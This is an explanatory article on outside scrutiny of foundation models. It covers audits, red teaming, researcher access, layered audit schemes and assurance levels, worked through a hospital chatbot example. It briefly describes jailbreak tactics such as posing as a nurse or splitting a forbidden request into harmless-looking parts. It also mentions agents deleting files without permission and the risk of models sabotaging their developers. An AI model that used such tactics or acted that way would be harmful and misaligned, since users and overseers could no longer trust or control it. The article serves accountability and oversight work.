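# External scrutiny of foundation models through audits, red teaming and researcher access

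## What external scrutiny is and what it is for

External scrutiny of foundation models is the examination of large artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the companies that train them, by people who do not answer to those companies. These people include academics, government institutes, nonprofit laboratories, consultancies and curious individuals. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) include three activities in the term: auditing, red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and research by outsiders who have access to a model. They want this work to show what a model can do, whether it reliably does what its users and its developer intend, and how it affects the world. Users need that information to choose a system, campaigners need it to press for changes, and lawmakers need it to write suitable rules.

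### One model under many products

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The company, called the developer, trains the model to predict missing pieces of an enormous body of text or images. This needs no human labelling and gives the model general abilities that nobody programmed one by one. Others can then adapt the model with far less data. For example, a business can train it further on a small set of its own examples or put written instructions before each customer's message.

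Almost anyone can afford to adapt a foundation model, though few companies can afford to train one. Most businesses never hold a copy of the model they use. Their software sends text to the developer's computers through an interface and receives a reply, so a bank, a school and a hospital can all run assistants on one model whose training data none of them has seen. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that nearly all the best language systems were already adapted from a handful of models. They considered this useful because one improvement reaches every product at once, but dangerous because every product inherits the same defects.

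The developer of a foundation model knows how it behaved in testing, but other people bear the risk of its errors. A hospital that uses the model knows its patients but takes the model largely on trust, and a patient who follows a wrong answer about a medicine may not even know which model produced it.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits in three layers, covering the developer, the model and the products. It argues that checks are needed both at the developer and where the harm happens, such as a hospital that uses a chatbot. The hospital can fix its own instructions to the chatbot, but only the developer can change what went into the training data.

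### Four ways to examine the same chatbot

An evaluation measures some property of a model or system, usually by giving it questions or tasks and scoring the results. Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Researcher access gives outside researchers permission and the technical means to study questions of their own choosing. An audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence about a system or organisation, judging it and reporting the result to those who need it.

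Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions about medicines. An evaluator asks it several hundred questions about drug interactions, compares its replies with answers pharmacists agreed on beforehand, and reports the share it gets wrong. A red team keeps trying to trick the chatbot until it recommends a dangerous dose. One member poses as a nurse in a hurry, and another breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. University researchers with access to the model and to anonymised conversations study whether patients who write poor English get worse advice, which neither the hospital nor the developer had thought to ask.

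The auditor starts from a claim or a rule. If the developer has stated that its model refuses to give doses and that staff review every reported error, the auditor studies the evaluator's scores and the red team's successful attacks, reads the error log, and interviews the staff. The auditor then gives a reasoned opinion on whether the statement is true. An audit may use other forms of scrutiny as evidence, but none of them is an audit on its own. A hospital that pays for red teaming and receives a list of successful attacks learns that failures exist, but not how common they are or whether the developer keeps its promises.

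What an external evaluator can find depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect or alter the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the values the model computes as it processes an input).

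### Kinds of audit

Mökander and colleagues collect several distinctions from earlier work on auditing, including the one between internal and external audits. Internal auditors work in a unit of the company that reports to its board. They can see nearly everything, but they may go easy on colleagues, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors are independent third parties. The public gives their findings more weight, but they usually see less.

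A compliance audit compares a company or a model with a fixed standard, while a risk audit is a broader search for what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone could not give adequate assurance about language models, since the standards did not yet exist. Auditors have more standards to use today, but gaps remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compared company policies and recent laws with a list of four risk areas and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor who checked only compliance with those two laws could pass a company without examining such harms.

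Auditors carry out an adversarial audit without the developer's help or any privileged access, mainly to expose harm. In a collaborative audit, the developer cooperates and gives auditors access, and the aim is to provide assurance and improve practice. These terms can mislead when applied to red teaming, which takes an attacker's approach but is often collaborative in this sense because the developer invites the red teamers in and fixes what they find.

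An audit before release can prevent harm, but it cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will try. An audit after release can examine real effects, either once or continuously. Because developers keep changing their models, a one-time audit becomes outdated, sometimes within days.

### The argument for accountability

Brundage and colleagues argue at length that independent people must see what the public cannot, because developers have reasons to understate risk, outsiders cannot judge claims they cannot check, and publishing everything would expose secrets. Each part of this argument can be disputed.

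*Developers have reasons to understate risk.* The company that sells a model also decides whether it is safe enough to sell, and does so while rivals prepare their own releases. Anderljung and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed evidence that their products were harmful. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports an opposing view from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says no company should release a product if it is not confident the product is safe. This view has some merit, because a developer whose model causes a disaster could lose customers and lawsuits, which gives it good reason to look for faults before release.

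But that incentive works only when people notice the harm and can trace it to the product, and a patient harmed by bad advice may do neither. Brundage and colleagues add that careful developers spend more on safety, while careless ones can make the same claims for less, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Other industries do not rely on the seller's confidence that a product is safe. Aircraft designs need official approval, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when regulators let a manufacturer do too much of its own certifying. Even a team acting in good faith can talk itself out of its doubts when it is close-knit and under a deadline.

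Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims without special access. Anderljung and colleagues note that users discovered many model capabilities only after release. Anyone with an account can test whether the hospital's chatbot refuses to give doses, but chatting with it will not show whether staff really review every error, or what the developer left out of the training data. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may also run powerful systems only inside the company, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards, and the public cannot test either. An auditor's time is therefore better spent on the claims that nobody else can check.

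*Publishing everything would expose secrets.* Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run a copy of it. Users' conversations are private, and a detailed account of how a model might help to build a biological weapon could help someone to build one. Critics can reply that secrecy also hides embarrassment, and that developers withhold far more than safety requires. Brundage and colleagues largely agree, and think legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining all the gaps in what developers report. Some developers do not even name the outside evaluators they have used. Developers should therefore simply publish much of what they now withhold, which requires no auditor. This leaves a narrower premise, that some material must stay confidential and that somebody outside the company should read it and say whether the developer was right to withhold it.

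The case for letting outsiders examine what the public cannot see holds only if they are independent and competent, and neither is guaranteed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the energy company for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, and failed to report the fraud that destroyed Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that small AI evaluators could come to depend on the companies they test in the same way. A dependent auditor is worse than none, because it makes the public less watchful. Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose rules on payment and disclosure, and a public body to oversee the auditors, but these have not been put in place for AI.

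Governments could audit models themselves, and the British and American institutes already test them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, so they favour private auditors under public supervision.

Competence is the harder problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research explained that it is difficult to draw conclusions from a test beyond its setting. Full access does not solve this problem. Still, Brundage and colleagues record that the two government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Outside testers can catch faults that insiders missed, which is reason enough to give them access even though they cannot guarantee that they have found every fault.

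### From algorithm audits to embedded evaluators

The practice began with simpler systems. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms with a method adapted from research on discrimination, in which investigators send employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. Foundation models changed what auditors had to study, since no single purpose defined what such a model ought to do. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, test early versions for dangerous abilities. The testers could not train the model further, did not see the final version and worked under a confidentiality agreement. Their group, now called METR, later insisted that nobody should describe this as an audit. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues,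 2023), written partly by employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, proposed independent expert scrutiny as a safety standard for the most capable models. That year, fifteen companies also signed voluntary White House commitments that called for outside red teaming.

Governments then became regular testers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. But Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access. The developers' public position shifted in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted in ways their makers did not expect. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to place outside evaluators inside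 the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would offer similar access. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on this work. The same day, more than 100 researchers signed a letter demanding that such evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they examine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. NPR noted that Accenture already had a separate deal with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. That month, six companies, including Nvidia, also signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

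## Dividing the work into governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer, the model and the products built on it, and to pass their findings from one audit to the next. Their three-layered approach lays down what to audit, when, and by which criteria. It does not settle who should do the work or how to make companies act on the results. (Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators are a different scheme with a similar name.)

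The proposal concerns large language models, the foundation models that read and write text, though most of it was expected to suit other foundation models too. It combines three older practices. IT auditors review how a company builds and checks its software, computer scientists test models, and product certifiers check that goods are safe and legal before they go on sale.

### Seven claims about auditing language models

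Mökander and colleagues based the approach on seven claims, which they drew from earlier audits of simpler systems and from the ways language models differ from those systems.

1. Compliance checks alone are not enough. Besides the lack of standards in 2023, a rule written for one sector does not fit a model that serves every sector.
2. Outsiders must carry out the audits. The known weaknesses of internal audits, collusion and ignored advice, grow worse when the technology advances quickly and rivals are close behind.
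3. The developer must cooperate. Testing a large model takes resources and expertise that the developer has and most auditors lack.
4. Auditors must examine the organisation as well as the technology. Careless collection of training data is best caught at the developer, while other faults appear only in a particular product.
5. Auditors need new technical methods. The old ones suited systems with one job, such as analysing X-ray images, and a language model has no single job.
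6. Auditors must test the model itself. Its developer cannot foresee every product that others will build on it, so those builders need a reliable account of its weaknesses.
7. Auditing must continue after release. Models turn out to have abilities that nobody predicted, and some go on learning from new data.

The demand for outside auditors can conflict with the demand for cooperation, because auditors who work closely with a developer may stop behaving like outsiders. Mökander and colleagues accept this as a reasonable worry, but they also seem to overstate the need for cooperation. In their own example of a study that changed company behaviour, researchers ran photographs through commercial face-analysis systems and found that the systems identified gender less accurately for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers did not need the companies' help, and the companies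 soon improved their products. Cooperation matters more when auditors want to read a company's files, which outside testing cannot reveal.

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer | The trained model and its training data | A product built on the model |
| Timing | Before the model reaches the market | After initial training, before anyone adapts or deploys it | Before the product's launch and continuously afterwards |
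| Access | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data | The model's weights, training methods and training data | The product's inputs and outputs, and public documents |
| Main readers | The developer's directors, with extracts for regulators and product builders | The developer's engineers and product builders | The public, at least in summary, and regulators |
| Obligatory? | For every developer | For every developer | Only for selected products |

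How thorough each audit should be is a separate choice, which schemes such as AI Assurance Levels address.

### Auditing the developer

One of governance auditors' three tasks is to review whether the company's procedures for building and checking models follow good practice and would catch the risks peculiar to language models. The company's own quality experts may miss problems because people who expect their procedures to work tend to overlook signs that they don't. Mökander and colleagues advise auditors to separate accountability from blame at this stage, since they depend on staff to speak openly.

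Auditors also create an audit trail, a dated record of the model's intended purpose and how the developer designed, trained and tested it. This record lets later auditors compare a product with the model's stated purpose, and having to justify choices in writing exposes trade-offs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that could keep such a record. It automatically logs technical changes, such as a new dataset or setting, and adds an entry whenever a person approves a dataset, clears a model for release or widens its use. Nobody can alter old entries without leaving traces. A governance auditor most needs the approvals, because a purely technical log would show that the model changed but not who allowed it.

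The remaining task is to map who is responsible for preventing each kind of failure. Mökander and colleagues take the quick repairs to the face-analysis systems as a sign that the companies could have found the fault earlier and that nobody had made sure they looked for it.

Governance audits require the fullest access, including interviews and confidential documents, under agreements that protect secrets. The paper calls this white-box auditing, a broader term than white-box access to a model's internals. It argues that auditors should see even the risky projects that a developer would rather not discuss in public. The full report goes to the directors, who decide what to do about it, and is usually not made public. Regulators and product builders get selected parts.

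### Auditing the model

A model with no fixed purpose is hard to judge. Auditors can examine features that do not depend on how the model is used, such as gaps in the training data, but searching an enormous dataset is slow and expensive. Mökander and colleagues think it is more promising to test the model on many possible uses and combine the scores. They recommend testing properties that are clearly linked to social or ethical risks, carry over into products, and can be measured with existing tools, and they give four examples.

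Performance is how well the model does its tasks. Auditors measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark loses its value once models match the human score, so the paper recommends using many. Robustness is how well the model copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and much of the evidence for it comes from red teaming. Information security is how hard it is to make the model reveal its training data, which may include names and social security numbers. To measure how much rare material a model has memorised, auditors need the training data as well as the model.

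Truthfulness is the hardest of the four to test. The paper suggests TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health and politics, which gives a percentage score. It warns that a high score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. A hospital or law firm therefore cannot treat the score as proof that a model is safe to use.

Model auditors need to inspect and alter the model and to study its training, but they do not need the company's internal documents. Even with this access, they cannot assess some harms. For example, they can trace a bias to the training data, but whether that bias amounts to unlawful discrimination depends on the country and on the decision the model is used to support.

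### Auditing the product

Application audits have two parts. In a functionality audit, auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal, ethical and within the uses that the developer intended for the model. A product with an unlawful purpose fails this audit even if it works well. In an impact audit, auditors study the product's effects on its users, other people and the environment, regardless of its purpose.

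Before launch, auditors can test the product in a sandbox (a controlled copy of its surroundings) or reason through plausible scenarios. Neither method reproduces everything that happens in real use, so the product also needs monitoring after launch. People can review samples of the output at intervals, or software can check all of it and flag anything that crosses a set limit. Auditors need little special access for this work, and existing bodies could do some of it. Medical devices, for instance, already go through testing and certification, which regulators could extend to cover any language model in the device.

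### A discharge-note tool in three audits

*Bridging the gap*, a paper on introducing language models into healthcare, lists discharge documents among the texts these models can write. It cites a study in which GPT-4 summarised clinical notes as completely and correctly as a clinician, and 28 times faster. Suppose a hospital builds a tool that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge note, which tells the patient and the family doctor what happened and which medicines to take. A hospital doctor corrects and signs each draft. The tool runs on a developer's model that the hospital accesses over the internet.

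When a record is very long, the model in this invented example sometimes misses a late entry that reverses an earlier one. One in twenty drafts based on long records includes an instruction for the patient to keep taking a medicine, perhaps a blood thinner, that the doctors had stopped. This almost never happens with short records.

Application auditors who do not know about the weakness test the tool on 300 past records. Only six of these are long, because most patients stay just a few days. If the tool has a 95 per cent chance of drafting each long record correctly, it has about a 74 per cent chance (0.95⁶) of getting all six right, in which case the auditors pass it. Model auditors working alone find the weakness because they test the model on many kinds of long documents. They list it as a minor entry in a table because they do not know that a hospital will rely on the model for its frailest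 patients. Governance auditors review the developer's procedures and do not see any discharge notes.

If the audits are connected, the application auditors receive the model auditors' report before they choose their sample. They now test 100 long records, expect about five bad drafts, and have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing none. The hospital can then limit the tool to short stays, or have a pharmacist compare every medicine list with the record. After launch, the hospital logs the doctors' corrections and sends them, without patients' details, to the developer, whose engineers can use them to improve the model and its documentation. The governance auditors check whether anyone at the developer reads such logs. They may find that hospitals' reports go to a sales team with no duty to pass them on. The weakness would then remain in the next version of the model, however carefully the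 hospital tested its tool.

Information travels in the same directions in the original proposal. Model auditors report limits to application auditors, application auditors send records of real use back to the developer, and governance auditors check that the developer has a working way to use those records. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) adds a list of what should pass between the audits, including training datasets, intended and prohibited uses, impact reports and analyses of failures. One firm need not do all three audits, since governance audits require knowledge of corporate management, model audits require knowledge of machine learning, and application audits require knowledge of the field, in this case medicine.

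The hospital example also shows a gap in the scheme. The last safeguard is the doctor's signature, and busy doctors who usually see good drafts may start signing without reading. The log of corrections would then shrink, as if the tool had improved. The scheme doesn't guarantee that an auditor will examine how the hospital supervises its staff, because Mökander and colleagues decided against governance audits of the organisations that build products. They thought there were too many of these organisations for such audits to be practical.

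In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and arranged the subject in four layers, one of which is human oversight. They found that writers often call for oversight without saying who should review the system, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule it. A hospital's application audit would benefit from including those questions. Chaturvedi and colleagues also criticize the three-layered approach for ignoring cybersecurity and for not connecting its audits to the laws now in force. The criticism about law is a little unfair, since the paper proposing that approach dates from 2023 and the EU adopted its AI Act a year later. Their own framework synthesizes other people's research, and they have not tested it. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* likewise recommends four layers for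 medical AI without describing current practice.

### Objections and admitted limits

Mökander and colleagues answered three objections in advance. One is that auditors should examine only products, since that is where harm happens. They reply that this is a false choice, because a developer remains responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages it controls.

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) revives the objection on practical grounds. Pinacho-Davidson argues that companies that rent a model cannot demand to see how its developer works, so they should focus on the product, which they can see. Under the plan, testers first run automated attacks on the model to find general faults. They grade each fault by the harm it could do and how easily it appears, so a dangerous answer to an ordinary question counts as worse than one that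 takes elaborate trickery. They then test the product with its actual users, rules and documents in mind to find out which faults matter there. The product also keeps a digitally signed record of how it produced each answer.

This is good advice for the hospital, which cannot send auditors into the developer's offices. But the plan would not uncover unread reports held by the sales team. The grading also suits accidents better than deliberate misuse, since someone who wants help with a weapon will make the effort to trick the model. Pinacho-Davidson presents the plan as a way to cope with secretive developers and does not claim that it replaces stronger oversight.

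Another objection is that no technical check can make a model ethical when people disagree about what is ethical. Some definitions of fairness are incompatible, and using more personal data may make a model more useful but reduce privacy. Mökander and colleagues agree, but say that audits at least expose such choices so that people can debate them. A last objection is that auditing is too difficult, because people keep retraining and republishing open models and nobody can define hate speech in a way everyone accepts. Mökander and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on any single procedure. Their reply gives a reason to try auditing but does not show that it works, and they acknowledge that research had not yet proved the effectiveness of the various proposals for governing language models.

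The paper also acknowledges three limits. The first is that values are hard to measure. Even the meaning of truthfulness is open to dispute, because a language model learns regularities in text, and nothing in that process makes it favour descriptions of the real world over descriptions of another coherent one. The paper favours workable definitions, and points out that courts settle disputes about truth every day without an agreed philosophical definition of it. But once developers know which measure auditors use, they can train models to score well on it without improving what it is meant to measure.

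Second, there was no established group of auditors. The paper compares private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofit organisations and international organisations, but does not settle which should do the audits or who should pay for them. This is the most serious of the three limits because every link in the hospital example depends on competent auditors. If nobody competent audits the model, the application auditors have no report to read, and the hospital cannot tell a real audit from an empty claim of one.

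Finally, auditing technology cannot address every risk. A model that translates well may put translators out of work because it works as intended. Building worse models would be a poor solution, so the paper leaves this problem to social and political reform.

### What changed in 2024

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar extended the scheme from language models to generative AI, which includes systems that produce images, audio and computer code. They kept the three layers but turned the seven claims into ordinary discussion and added examples from generative AI. Under information security, they describe how researchers recovered training images from image generators.

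They also dropped truthfulness from the properties that model auditors should test, perhaps because it has no obvious meaning for a picture. They kept performance, robustness and information security. The hospital's auditors should keep the older list, because they fear false statements in discharge notes.

The paper's fourth limit is that any fixed procedure will become outdated as systems grow more autonomous, complex and adaptable, and that it is hard to predict how an autonomous system will fail in changing surroundings.

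### Frequent updates

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, and smaller changes come in between. If the developer replaces the model behind the discharge-note tool, the hospital's test results apply to a model it no longer uses.

Gomez and colleagues propose three levels of internal audit, for the model, the systems around it and the company's governance, and estimate how quickly the results of each go out of date. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to trick it, while findings about governance last longest, because companies seldom change who may approve a release. These estimates rest on reasoning rather than measurement, but they suggest that auditors could repeat a fixed set of model tests at every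 update and review the developer's management once a year. The hospital could also rerun its 100 long records whenever the model changes, provided that the developer announces the change, and governance auditors can check that it does.

Governance audits last longest and cost least, but relying on them for those reasons would be a mistake. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents in 2017 but failed to repair known weaknesses, and attackers broke in.

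### Agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools to act, often with little supervision. If the hospital let its AI tool send the discharge note, order the medicines and book the next appointment, the tool could cause harm before a doctor had read anything it wrote.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found no information about outside testing for 23 of them. Only four had a system card (a developer's safety report) for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, but product builders cannot use unpublished results. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This favours model audits, since a few of them would provide information relevant to almost every agent in the index.

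Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. Staufer and colleagues say that the builder cannot anticipate every setting in which the agent will be used, and the customer deploying it cannot inspect the model. The three audit layers cover the model's developer and the customer but barely cover the builder, which chooses the agent's tools, memory and limits.

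Application auditors have to test the assembled system as well as its parts, because agents may behave differently when connected to other agents than when tested alone, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns. They also need better records than a list of outputs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says that an auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who or what was responsible, and whether anyone has tampered with the record. If the hospital requires a doctor's approval before the agent sends a note, but the log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed, however detailed the log is otherwise. Keeping good records need not slow an agent much. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and recording it in a protected log typically added 8.3 milliseconds.

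With so many actions to review, auditors may want AI systems to help. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that a checker built on the same model as the agent is likely to share its blind spots. They use a formula from survey sampling, in which n checkers whose errors have a correlation of ρ (0 when their errors are unrelated, 1 when they always err together) count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent checkers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers count as fewer than two, and no group of any size counts as more than two. If the hospital's agent and all its checkers run on one model, they could all overlook the same late entry in a long record. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat the three layers as describing only what the auditors examine. A reader must also ask how much the auditors could see, who controls them, which components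 they share with the system they audit, and who could have altered the evidence.

### Models that never leave the developer

The three-layered approach is least suited to models that a developer uses only internally. Mökander and colleagues schedule the model audit before release, so a model that is never released may never receive one. Application auditors also have no product to examine. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether companies assess internal systems the way they assess released ones.

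Using a model inside the company can be riskier than releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff sometimes work with versions trained to comply with any request, and that internal systems may write the company's code or start new training runs. In January 2026, they found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act covered internal use but left important terms undefined and gave regulators summaries rather than test results. The EU's AI Act appeared to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exception for pure research. A proposed US federal law would have been enforceable only after release.

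Governance audits can still cover unreleased models, since Mökander and colleagues wanted auditors to see projects that a developer prefers to keep quiet. Gomez and colleagues usefully replace the products in the original scheme with the systems around the model. Their auditors ask who can use an unreleased model, whether anyone monitors what it does, and how quickly staff could stop it. An outside auditor could ask the same questions, and could start the model audit when employees first use the model for real work instead of waiting for its release.

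## Setting the scope and the level of assurance

Whoever commissions an audit must decide exactly what the auditor will check and how much of the evidence the auditor will verify rather than accept on the developer's word. "The new model might help criminals break into hospital computers" is a reasonable worry but a poor audit question, because almost any test could seem to answer it and none could prove it false.

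### From a worry to an audit question

Suppose a group of hospitals is worried about a model due for release in May. The hospitals' auditor finds a claim in the developer's safety policy that could turn out to be false, and writes down how to test it.

| Part of the question | The hospitals' version |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not write working code for breaking into hospital software |
| System and version | The release candidate of 20 April, with the filters, hidden instructions and tools that customers will get |
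| Criteria | 300 requests that security specialists write beforehand; code counts as working if it breaks into a test copy of the software |
| Period | Tests in late April; the conclusion lapses after six months, or sooner if the model, filters or tools change |
| Evidence against the claim | One working attack |

The version tested matters because filters and tools change what a model does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. That set-up suits a study of what a model can do, but it would not suit a check of the hospitals' claim, which concerns what customers will receive.

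Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to register their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing results. Otherwise, an auditor who finds attacks that almost work can decide that they don't count. Auditors still have to write many of these criteria themselves, because no generally accepted set is detailed enough. NAAIMES (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has published its first guidance for outside evaluators, which may make their methods more consistent.

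As in the discharge-note example, a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the model writes working code for 1 request in 100, then 50 unrelated requests have only about a 40 per cent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), while 300 have a 95 per cent chance.

Some developers make claims too weak to be worth checking. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it thought about safety before deploying its system. They therefore want auditors to check whether a company's statements are true and also to judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

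### Which risks, and how much of the company

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several co-authors work for organisations that test models or help to insure them, and these organisations would gain business if the proposal succeeded.

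The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. It limits audits to harms traceable to what a company did or failed to do, and sorts these into four categories. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development. Unintended system behaviour includes an agent deleting important files without permission. Information security covers the theft or sabotage of models and the exposure of users' data. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

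Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little damage. It deliberately omits slow changes to society, so a hospital worried that relying on AI will erode its doctors' skills would need a different study.

The hospitals' question concerns one version of one model. A good answer could still mislead them about the developer in four ways that Brundage and colleagues describe. A developer keeps many systems, and the auditor may examine the safest one while a business partner uses another with looser filters. The developer may later connect the audited model to a new tool that makes it more dangerous, although the model itself has not changed. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a program splits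 an attack into harmless-looking steps and has the model carry out each one. Finally, a product may have strong safeguards while the model's weights are poorly protected from theft. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and anyone who stole the hospitals' model could run it without the filters.

One recommendation is that auditors treat the whole company as the main subject and examine its models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making together. Hardware is included because the company may have used unaccounted-for computing time to train a model the auditors don't know about.

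Developers have described a narrower role for outsiders. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessments as a way to confirm particular claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards "where appropriate". A narrow assessment is quicker and easier to interpret, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may cover only one part of a company. A narrow assessment becomes a problem when the company advertises the result as a judgment of everything it does.

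### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions, not the company itself, so an auditor could reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
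|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors study one system through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. They can try several versions, turn filters on and off, and see the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it gives to words. They also receive an outline of the safeguards, an organisation chart and interviews with a few key staff. They take most of the company's statements on trust, including its account of how it trained the model. An audit at this level could fairly conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that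 the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and anything the company chose to hide. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

AAL-2 auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They have grey-box access to several important systems and read the company's full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They rerun some of the company's tests, ask staff in different departments how decisions are made in practice, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that what they did not sample resembles what they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They could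 reasonably conclude that the company's test results are repeatable and that it followed its own release procedure for this model.

At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision over several years, with white-box access to every model and ongoing access to internal messages about safety. They assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could conclude that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. Tampered chips or collusion among several parties could still defeat the audit, so someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

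At AAL-4, auditors could satisfy a sceptic that a company had kept to agreed limits, even if it had tried hard to break them. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Auditors must still trust that nobody has invented an unknown way to evade the checks or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

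They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their target date for making AAL-2 feasible has passed, but many tests are too short even for AAL-1. In September 2026, NPR reported that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such tests, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

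Embedded evaluators could help with the continuous checking that AAL-3 requires, but embedding alone does not meet that level, which also requires funding from someone other than the audited company. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* described the evaluators' funding as still unsettled.

### A two-week test on the scale

Suppose the developer gives the hospitals' auditor ten business days with the release candidate. The auditor can switch the filters off and see the model's reasoning and word probabilities. The developer also provides an outline of its safeguards, an organisation chart, a signed statement about training and two interviews. None of the 300 requests yields a working attack with the filters on, but nine do with them off.

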